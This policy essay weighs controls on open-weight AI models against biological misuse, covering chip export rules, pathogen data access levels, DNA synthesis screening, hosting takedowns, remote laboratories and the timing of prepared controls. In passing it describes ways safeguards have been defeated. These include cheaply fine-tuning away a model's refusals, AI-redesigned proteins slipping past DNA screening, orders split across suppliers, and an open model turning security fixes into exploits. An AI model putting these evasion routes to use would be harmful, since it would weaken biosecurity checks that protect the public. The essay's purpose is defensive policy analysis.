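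The harm to poorer countries is a more difficult objection. Sharma explains that governments adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap and seem to offer control. Some of Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on both American and Chinese base models, so that their developers depend on neither country. They have good reason to be careful, because the United States announced limits on many countries' access to advanced chips in the Diffusion Rule, then abandoned them within months.

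Sharma also thinks open weights give these countries less independence than they appear to. A country may own its copy of a model but still rely on foreign chips, cloud services and engineers trained on one company's products, and it will want the next version. In her view, the United States should offer good open models with affordable computing power and financing. A broad US restriction on open weights would make that impossible and leave China to supply the open models.

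A narrow control would do far less damage. A clinic in Malawi that needs a translation model loses nothing if a developer cannot publish a tool for predicting how viruses spread, and countries with few hospital beds would suffer badly in a pandemic. The control would mainly hurt researchers in those countries who study outbreaks and have no easy way to join a list of approved laboratories. A developer could let them use the model through a hosted service, but they would need a reliable connection and money for it. After June 2026, they would also know that the US government could cut off their access the same day it sent a letter.

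## Controls on data, computing power, hosting and DNA synthesis

A government that cannot stop Moonshot from posting a model can still act on what developers need before a release and what attackers need afterward. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that many people have to go through and few suppliers control. Experience with older controls gives him some support, as Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods.

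Controls to prevent biological weapons could apply to training data, the chips that train and run models, the sites that host them, the companies that make DNA to order, and the laboratories that run experiments for customers.

### Pathogen data

Laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves are slow and expensive to produce, whereas computing power and code are easy to get. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues think controls on data may be among the most effective ways to keep dangerous biological abilities from spreading. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The five levels proposed in 2026 come with increasingly strict conditions of access:

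| Level | Examples of data | Condition of access | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Records of use, download limits, alerts about unusual behavior |
| 2 | Measurements of which species an animal virus can infect, or how long it survives in the environment | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
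| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use | Analysis in a secure computing environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better or do more harm than natural ones | Screening in advance | As for Level 3, plus facial recognition and a record of the data's origin |

In the secure environments used for the top two levels, researchers send their code to the data rather than downloading it. The code runs on isolated machines, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England analyze patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the raw weights would also have to stay inside the environment. This control on weights would be easier to defend in court than an export license, at least for borrowed data, because researchers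 accept it in return for access. A laboratory that made its own measurements has not agreed to any such condition, so a rule against sharing them would raise the free speech problem again.

The rules would bind all scientists in the country, including those without government funding, but only for new data. Developers could get around them mainly by continuing to use the viral genomes already in public databases, so restrictions at Level 1 would achieve little for known viruses. Restrictions make more sense at Levels 3 and 4, where the most useful measurements may not exist yet, though a laboratory abroad could make and publish them.

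Supporters of open science object to restrictions because shared data speeds up discovery and lets other scientists check results. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and would leave most data unrestricted for this reason. They also note that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Their proposal therefore includes an independent Pathogen Data Board, guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for the secure environments, which small laboratories could not afford.

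It would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. That exemption could come too late. Scientists posted the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, when officials had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Under the proposed levels, that genome would have been new Level 1 data, and someone would have had to decide that the outbreak was significant before scientists could share it freely. A better rule would presume that any unfamiliar virus found in patients qualifies for the exemption.

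Data controls could also benefit open models. If the data needed to retrain a model for harm is hard to get, publishing its weights is less worrying.

### Advanced chips

The United States has required licenses for shipping advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not controlled such rentals or the foreign use of hosted software, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2026, BIS moved to close this gap in the same rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The aim was to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

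Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is

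**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips**

BIS decides on license applications case by case. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies to a data center operator that starts serving such customers later, even if it played no part in the original purchase. Operators that already served them have until February 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

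A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

BIS applied the license to the chips rather than to customers' remote use of them, perhaps because its authority over remote access is in doubt. The Senate had still not voted on the House bill that would settle the question by the summer, according to Gear Live.

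The rule already seems to be costing money. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of figures from the chip research firm of that name, puts the AI cloud business delayed or canceled since November 19 at $12.58 billion. It also reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If that is even roughly right, smuggling and loopholes have been supplying Chinese developers on a large scale. Chinese companies may have acquired chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). A company could also rent smaller amounts at several data centers, since BIS adds them together only if they are linked. Some chips are also available legally, because since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review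 Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

Even strict enforcement would only slow the development of future models. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and takes longer to train a successor to Kimi K3. But the weights of Kimi K3 have been public since July, and a cloud company in Canada can run them for Canadian customers without supplying computing power to Moonshot. The rule might encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights, because other companies would then provide the chips that foreign users need.

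It does very little about biological design tools. BIS gives the development of weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the rule, yet a developer can train these tools well below the threshold. Assuming that 760 H100s run at 40% of their top speed, which is a fairly typical figure, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The training times are then:

| Model | Training operations | Time on 760 H100s |
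|---|---|---|
| General model at the old 4E091 threshold | 10^26 | About 10.5 years |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10^24 | About 11 weeks |
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | About 12 hours |
| Small viral-genome model from the earlier example | 1.2 × 10^21 | About an hour |

One rented chip could train the last of these in about five weeks. A threshold low enough to prevent that would cover ordinary university computers, and it would still not apply to any developer outside the embargoed countries.

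### Repositories and cloud providers

Most people get open weights from a few websites and run the largest models on rented machines. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't work and focus on the companies that provide access to models. The government could tell a site like Hugging Face to remove a named model, refuse new uploads of it, or release it only to people who identify themselves and explain why they want it. Hugging Face already lets developers restrict downloads in this last way. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also looks for options between fully open and fully closed models.

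Releasing a new model only to approved users who are barred from sharing it also keeps it under the EAR. An order to remove a file that is already public is harder to justify. US law has a routine procedure for taking down material that infringes copyright but none for dangerous weights, and a hosting site could challenge a removal order on the same free speech grounds as a developer.

Removing a model from hosting sites has limited effect once people have copies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them on a file-sharing network about a week after the announcement, and Meta's takedown requests to hosting sites did not get them back. Automatic blocking is also easy to avoid, because sites recognize a known file by its digital fingerprint, which changes completely if someone alters a single weight. People routinely alter many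 more when they compress or fine-tune a model. Chinese repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope could also keep offering a file after American ones had removed it.

Removal is more promising for a specialized model that few people have noticed. If only thirty accounts have downloaded a viral-genome model on its first day, the hosting site can take it down and the developer can ask those users to delete it. This works only if somebody recognizes the danger within hours, and nobody could check whether the users had deleted their copies.

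Cloud providers have more influence over very large models because few individuals own enough hardware to run them. At half a byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about ten H200 chips. Evo 2, a biological model, fits on one. Like the chip rule, a duty on cloud companies would therefore affect general models far more than biological tools.

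When a cloud company offers an open model as a service, it can filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Such requirements are easiest to apply to hosted services. A customer who rents servers and installs the model privately is harder to supervise, because the provider normally doesn't look at what its customers run. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models. The proposal never took effect, and it would not have covered customers who only wanted to run a finished model.

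### DNA synthesis orders

A model can write out the genome of a virus, but somebody still has to make the DNA. Laboratories usually order it from a specialist company, which builds the sequence chemically. Many large suppliers already screen orders with software that compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA, and can refuse the order or report it.

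Screening DNA synthesis orders works the same way whether the customer got help from Kimi K3, a closed model or a textbook. Officials don't have to decide which models are dangerous, and it doesn't matter if a model was published in Beijing. Screening would not stop someone who stole a live virus from a laboratory or extracted ricin from castor beans.

In the United States, DNA synthesis screening has depended mostly on voluntary commitments and conditions on research funding. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It did not bind privately funded buyers, or suppliers willing to forgo federally funded customers. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and add ways to enforce it, but they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy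 Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department make screening mandatory. The European Commission proposed its own screening requirements in December 2025.

Some binding rules apply to the DNA itself. Suppliers need an export license to send genetic material from certain listed pathogens abroad, and separate federal rules restrict who may possess DNA or RNA that can produce the most dangerous viruses. But neither set of rules specifies how suppliers should screen domestic orders of short fragments.

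Short fragments are a serious weakness in screening. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A customer can also split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole sequence. Under the 2024 framework, the shortest sequence that suppliers must check was due to fall from 200 letters to 50. This would make splitting harder but also produce more false alarms, because short sequences are more likely to match something harmless.

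AI design tools create a newer problem for DNA screening. In a *Science* paper cited by Bloomfield and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team of experts in the United States, Britain and Switzerland used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that they might still function but had unfamiliar sequences. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After updates that the team helped make, the programs caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The results are a good argument for testing screening programs frequently, which would be easier if BIS created the license exception for biosecurity tests that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

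Laboratories can also avoid DNA suppliers by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. BIS requires licenses to export machines that can produce long sequences with few errors, but export controls do not apply to sales within the United States. The 2024 framework extended its conditions to manufacturers of these machines. Software on the machines can check a sequence before it is made, but owners may be able to bypass that software, and older machines may have none.

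A mandatory rule for all DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines would close the largest of these gaps with a modest burden on customers. Most orders would pass automatically, though a virologist with a legitimate project might wait a few days for a check. Suppliers in countries without such a rule would remain a problem, but an attacker would have to find one and get the package through customs.

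### Automated and remote laboratories

Someone who obtains DNA must still turn it into a virus, and the 2025 laboratory trial suggested that beginners have trouble with the steps involved. Remote laboratories could make those steps easier. A customer sends instructions over the internet, robots carry them out, and the laboratory returns the data or the finished material. AI models can already write such instructions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut by 40% the cost of making a protein without living cells. But staff still prepared the materials, and this process is much simpler than growing a virus.

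Laboratories in the United States that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, whether people or robots do the work. The 2024 screening framework covered sellers of DNA and of machines that make it, so a remote laboratory that handles only harmless materials could accept an anonymous customer without violating it. The government could require operators of remote laboratories to verify customers, keep records, and have a biologist review any experiment with a virus that infects people. Because there are few commercial operators, these rules would cost little to introduce.

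The review would be difficult because most steps in making a virus are ordinary laboratory work, such as growing human cells, which is routine in cancer research. An attacker could send each step to a different laboratory. The operators would notice only if they compared customers, and they have commercial reasons not to. A well-funded group could also buy its own robots.

Sending foreign customers unpublished results about how to make a listed pathogen may already require an export license. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, many such exports to members of the Australia Group need no license. A foreign customer whose experiment looks harmless would not face this control.

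### How these controls compare with a control on release

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes that each rule should bind whoever controls the decision in question, and that governments should block a release only when other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time. By that standard, mandatory DNA screening should come before a control on weights. It works after a release, applies to users of every model, and costs researchers little. Controls on new Level 3 and 4 data are the best complement for design tools. The chip rule has other purposes and adds almost nothing against biological misuse.

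The argument for keeping a release control in reserve is that the physical checks can all fail together. A model that taught people to disguise DNA orders and divide up experiments would weaken several at once. The other measures also do little about hacking, because an attacker who has the weights needs no laboratory. The speeds and costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Control | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Cost to legitimate research |
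|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Days by letter, months by rule | Developers under US law | Officials can lift a delay, but nobody can undo a release | High for restricted models, none for others |
| New pathogen data | Years before it makes much difference | Laboratories under the rule, but not existing data | Officials can open data later but cannot recall leaks | Moderate for virologists, low for others |
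| Advanced chips | In force, with effects over months or years | Chip suppliers and data centers serving companies in embargoed countries | High, since BIS can grant licenses | Low for biology, higher for foreign AI research |
| Hosting | Hours for a named file | Sites and cloud companies under the government's authority | A site can restore a file but cannot recall copies | Low for a few models, high for broad checks |
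| DNA synthesis screening | Already common, but a binding law could take a year or more | Customers of covered suppliers, whichever model they use | High, since a supplier can release a delayed order | Low, mostly short delays |
| Automated laboratories | Months | Customers of covered operators | High until an experiment is finished | Low if review covers only risky work |

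## Whether to prepare controls before they are needed

A control held in reserve helps only if officials can impose it before someone publishes the dangerous model. In 2024, biosecurity researchers advised the US government to prepare such a control without imposing it. Their argument depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones and how quickly a government can act, and data on both are now available.

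### The argument for readiness

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the case in its March 2024 comment to NTIA. Put in order, its argument is:

1. AI models are improving so fast that the abilities of today's open models are a poor guide to those of models a few years away.
2. Other barriers to making a weapon are also falling, because machines do more and more laboratory work and some are available for remote hire.
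3. Nobody can recall published weights, and other people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards or add new abilities.
4. There is therefore a reasonable probability that open models will eventually give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon.
5. Open models also have large benefits, and the evidence of added danger in 2024 was weak, so the center did not want a control at that time.
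6. The government should instead prepare narrow controls that it can use "when and if they become relevant".

There was already good evidence for the third step. Researchers at MIT had spent $200 on computing to fine-tune Llama 2 70B until it answered virology questions from users who openly said they planned to release a bioweapon. The evidence for the first step was weaker. In an OpenAI study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher than experts without it on all five measures of attack planning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The center also pointed out that nobody had tested chatbots together with biological design tools, or chatbots deliberately trained on virology papers.

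The prediction has come true on written tests, where open models now outscore virologists, but not yet in the laboratory, where the 2025 trial found little benefit for beginners. The fourth step has no date attached, so it is easy to accept and almost impossible to refute.

Other commenters wanted preparation for different reasons, or did not want it. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asked BIS for a strategy covering everything from chipmaking to model weights. CNAS worried that Chinese laboratories could download models that US chip controls kept them from training. Microsoft and a software industry association warned that broad controls would hold back American companies.

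### NTIA's decision not to restrict

NTIA considered whether to restrict the weights of dual-use models, monitor the models while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose the second option. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says the government should not restrict weights "at this time" but should keep open the possibility of restricting some classes of model later.

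Besides citing the lack of evidence, NTIA argued that a ban would prevent researchers from studying open models, so the government would learn less about whether the ban was justified. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The two recommendations would prepare the government for different things. NTIA mostly wanted officials to notice danger sooner, while the Johns Hopkins center also wanted a legal tool ready for use. NTIA did not examine legal powers in detail, and its one example of an existing power was the Export Administration Act, which Congress had largely repealed in 2018 when it passed ECRA. An agency that followed only NTIA's advice could spot a dangerous capability early enough but then need a year to work out what the law allowed it to do.

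### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in leading closed models and its appearing in open ones. During that time, officials can study the ability in closed models and decide whether to restrict it.

Let L be the length of the runway, counted from the release of the closed model. Let D be the time officials need to detect the ability, and A the time they then need to put a control into force. The control can come before the open release only if

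**D + A < L**

For example, if the runway is six months and detection takes two, officials would have less than four months to write, approve and publish a rule.

### How long the runway is

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

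AISI considers the network result weaker because it used few network simulations. It also didn't try hard to get the open models to perform at their best, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

Several other estimates exist, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 in the summer (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

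| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
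| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models. They also depend on what counts as catching up, and the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls Epoch AI's definition generous. The lag shows no clear trend. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested on behalf of CNAS that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that it had grown slightly by May, but AISI's figures for hacking showed it shrinking.

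Officials should probably plan for a lag of about three months, the short end of the range, because the first open model to reach an ability matters more than the average one. They also can't know how long the current lag will be until it is over. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In CAISI's tests that summer, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points for building exploits, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. By September, an American developer reported that Z.AI's next model was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which would make the lag about five months.

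### The runway in biology

AISI says that its hacking result cannot be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for biology, but two cases give a rough idea.

One example is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which matched the company's earlier o3 model on external biology tests. Epoch AI's data lists release dates of April 16, 2025, for o3 and August 5 for gpt-oss, a lag of 111 days. But OpenAI made both models and chose when to release the second, so the lag is weak evidence of how fast a competitor could have caught up.

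The other case concerns design tools. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the open model Boltz-1 came out six months after its competitor, Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3. The lag for such tools could grow. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), NTI expects shortages of good data to widen the gap between open and proprietary models. A company with its own laboratory measurements would then keep its lead until somebody else repeated the experiments.

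SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones in general. That is a reasonable working figure for chatbots in biology, but it could easily be wrong by two months either way.

### How long detection takes

Detection can begin before the closed model is public. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI released it. When this happens, D is less than zero and officials have more time.

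Testing the model is the quick part, however. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's written tests, but earlier models had also beaten experts, so officials could not have known from another high score whether anything important had changed. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually rather than at a clear threshold.

Officials who wanted laboratory evidence would wait much longer. The 2025 trial took eight weeks of bench work, and researchers also had to recruit participants, prepare materials and analyze the results. Even a quick trial would take about six months from start to finish, which alone could use up all the time available.

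### How long a control takes

BIS can act within a day. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic the day after Amazon's warning and, according to SecureBio, reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. A letter to an open model's developer could take effect just as quickly if BIS sent it before the upload.

New rules take far longer to write than to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday, according to Morrison Foerster. The public had 60 days to comment afterward. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, calls the rule "long-awaited", and it came eighteen months after Commerce promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which had taken about a year to prepare. A realistic value of A for a complicated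 new rule is therefore twelve months or more.

Officials can do most of that work before the danger appears. Lawyers can choose the legal route, agencies can agree on which models to cover, and BIS can draft the text. When a worrying model arrives, officials still have to attach the evidence, check that the draft fits the case and get signatures. Finishing these steps within a month seems achievable, although no agency has tried it with an AI model.

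| Response | D | A | D + A | If L is 4 months | If L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, begun after detection | 1 month | 12 months | 13 months | Too late | Too late |
| Rule drafted beforehand | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | In time | In time |
| Rule drafted beforehand, after a laboratory trial | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | Too late | Just too late |
| Letter to one developer | 1 month | A few days | About 1 month | In time | In time |

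There is still reason to prepare a rule even though officials can send letters, as in the last row. A rule would apply to every developer under US law, whereas a letter binds only one company, so any developer that officials overlook can still publish. The legal basis for using a letter to stop a publication is also doubtful.

### When an open model comes first

Officials have time to prepare only if a closed model reaches the capability before an open one. This is usually the case for chatbots but not for biological design tools, many of which are open from release. Evo 2, for example, had no closed predecessor for officials to study. In such cases L is zero, and any rule that officials start to apply after the release is too late.

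The only substitute for the runway is advance notice of the release itself. If a developer gives notice N days before uploading the weights, officials have to finish within that period:

**D + A < N**

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before it posted the weights. In that time, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested the model for hacking ability and found it, but neither government could order Moonshot to delay the release. An American developer could have released a model just as quickly, because a month-long procedure could not have been completed in eleven days.

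Preparing a control without imposing one leaves a gap for models that are open from the start, because officials would need a rule already in force that requires notice before publication. The rule could be very light, covering only a few kinds of model and requiring only an email, as the encryption rule does. But it would still apply before anyone had found a dangerous model.

### What preparation is worth

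Even if a control could be ready in time, preparing it might cost more than it is worth. The decision resembles paying for an option in finance, where the buyer pays a small amount now for the right to act later and may never use it. Preparing pays if

**p × q × H > C + f × F**

The symbols stand for:

- **p**, the chance that a developer under US law will be about to publish a dangerous model during the period in question
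- **q**, how much preparation raises the chance of acting before that release
- **H**, the expected harm that a timely control would avert
- **C**, the cost of preparing and of keeping the preparations current
- **f**, how much preparation raises the chance of a false alarm, meaning a control on a model that was not dangerous
- **F**, the cost of that false alarm

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that over three years p is 5%, preparation raises the chance of acting in time by 40 percentage points, and the work costs $30 million. If a timely control lowers the chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion by one in a thousand, H is $10 billion. Suppose too that preparation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm, which would cost $1 billion in lost research and business. Then

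**Benefit: 0.05 × 0.4 × $10 billion = $200 million**

**Cost: $30 million + 0.1 × $1 billion = $130 million**

Preparation is worthwhile on these numbers, but small changes can reverse the result.

| Assumption changed | Benefit | Cost | Worth preparing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $130 million | Yes |
| Preparing costs twice as much | $200 million | $160 million | Yes |
| The chance of need is 1%, not 5% | $40 million | $130 million | No |
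| An equivalent foreign model comes first half the time | $100 million | $130 million | No |
| The same, but limits on the power halve the added risk of a false alarm | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |

The risk of a false alarm matters much more than the salaries of lawyers and testers. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the consequences of controlling too much are just as dire as those of controlling too little, but harder to explain. For example, nobody notices when a university group fails to design a drug because it could not get a model.

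The value of f could also be negative, because a government with no tests or criteria may still act, as happened in June 2026, and is then more likely to restrict the wrong model. If preparation reduces false alarms, it is worthwhile for almost any values of the other figures. H is the least certain figure, since nobody knows whether a delay would lower the chance of a pandemic by one in a thousand or one in a million. At one in a million, the benefit in the first row would be $200,000, far less than the cost of preparing.

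Imposing the control immediately would spare officials from having to detect a danger and respond before time ran out. But it would burden developers and users every year, including years in which no dangerous model appeared, and researchers would lose the chance to gather the evidence that NTIA wanted.

### Thin evidence and early use

Thin evidence of danger is a good argument against imposing a control but a weaker one against preparing it, because preparation is cheap and the government can abandon it. Some critics think the evidence is too thin to justify any work on controls, but the table above suggests that officials who wait for conclusive evidence will be too late for the release. The critics' objection is more serious for biological design tools, where officials would do better to spend the money on developing tests first.

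A more political worry is that officials will use a power because they have it. Controls drafted in advance make it easier for a nervous official to act after one alarming demonstration, or for a hostile one to punish a company. The June order is evidence on both sides. Officials acted hastily without a prepared procedure, so leaving the government unprepared did not protect Anthropic. But the order also showed how far the government would stretch an existing power, and SecureBio notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

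Whether officials should prepare controls in advance depends on what those controls contain. A license requirement with no limits would justify the critics' fear. Vagle's proposal to build free speech protections into any licensing regime would make misuse harder. Officials would have to write those protections into the draft, since nobody is likely to add them during an emergency.

### Deterrence and rushed releases

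The prospect of a control might also discourage people from developing open models. An investor might avoid an open-weight company if the government could stop its main product at any time. Microsoft told NTIA in 2024 that undue burdens on how developers release their models could have "chilling and unintended consequences" for American innovation. The August 2026 version of the industry's open letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that American leadership depends less on any one frontier model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector.

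This harm is real, but part of it exists already. Since June 2026, any developer has had reason to fear a private letter based on criteria it has never seen. If a published rule covered only a few biological abilities, nearly all developers would know they had nothing to worry about. Microsoft asked for clarity in 2024, when it urged NTIA to align its definition of widely available models with the meaning of "published" in the EAR. Secret preparation would be the worst choice for investment, because developers would hear rumors of a control without learning whether it applied to them.

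However, published criteria may also lead a developer that expects a control next month to upload its model this week. BIS limits such rushes by putting rules into force almost as soon as it announces them. China went further in October, when it published draft export restrictions and required registration from the same day. A US notice requirement could work the same way, though a developer could still rush to publish while officials were debating whether to adopt one.

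### Stale definitions and foreign models

A definition written today may not fit the model that eventually causes concern. NTIA warned that advances in algorithms and chips could gradually make any numerical measure out of date. Thresholds based on test scores can also become outdated. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, a difference within the margin of error, even though Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits. A threshold on that test would no longer separate the best open model from the best closed one.

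Officials can reduce this problem by keeping the choice of legal route, the deadlines and the right of appeal the same for years, while testers revise the scores and comparison models every few months. Outdated criteria could be worse than none if officials trusted them. Because the revisions have to continue, the $30 million in the example is not a single payment. Just Security opposes general export controls on open models and prefers to judge each model individually, which would also avoid fixed definitions.

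The objection that foreign models will arrive first is harder to answer, because if they do, a US control can be on time and still prevent almost no harm. Even a successful control may not stay effective. Truth on the Market cites research on a 2007 US rule that restricted certain exports to China. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

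As a partial answer, CNAS suggested in 2024 that the United States could encourage the spread of models level with Chinese ones or slightly ahead, and discourage the spread of only its most advanced capabilities. A prepared control would then stay unused whenever an equivalent foreign model was already public. This would avoid pointless restrictions but make the control less likely ever to be useful, especially for general chatbots.

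### Whether the moment has already passed

Another criticism is that the government should have prepared in 2024 and is now too late. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in biology, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. With a lag of four to eight months, open models should have reached that level by the spring of 2026. By November, all 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored above experts on the pathogen test. A control on expert-level answers to written questions about viruses would now come too late. SecureBio similarly concludes that safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while open models that answer the same questions are freely available.

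Open-weight models have passed at least one worrying threshold in hacking, too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

But no single advance would make every control useless. The Johns Hopkins center was worried about models that substantially help people bring back or enhance pandemic viruses, and high scores on written tests do not show that open models can do this. A model that could guide a beginner through making a virus, or run the laboratory robots itself, would be a further advance, as would a design tool that reliably predicted which mutations help a virus spread. These advances may never come, or may come first from a Chinese AI lab. If one comes first in an American closed model, officials may have about four months before an open model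 matches it, so they would need to have prepared most of the controls beforehand.

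## What agencies would prepare in advance

Most of this preparation would be routine office work, such as choosing tests, drafting a rule and finding out whom to call at each company. Because the agencies involved seldom work together, someone would also have to decide in advance which test result should make them act.

### NTIA's indicators, thresholds and responses

In 2024 NTIA recommended that the government keep a list of risks that future open models might pose, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose a leading indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. A leading indicator, such as a closed model's score on a laboratory test, shows what open models will probably be able to do later. An indicator can also be something outside the model, such as how easily people can buy a material that a weapon requires. When the indicator reached the threshold, officials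 would consider the responses they had prepared.

NTIA's *Appendix* works through an example in which a language model helps someone in the United States make a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person needs to succeed with the model's help, and the other is how easy the materials are to get. Specialists would estimate both by testing the best open and closed models, and would check whether a model can suggest substitutes for materials that are hard to buy. They would then look up the possible responses in a grid:

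| Source of materials | Average adult can succeed | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
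| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
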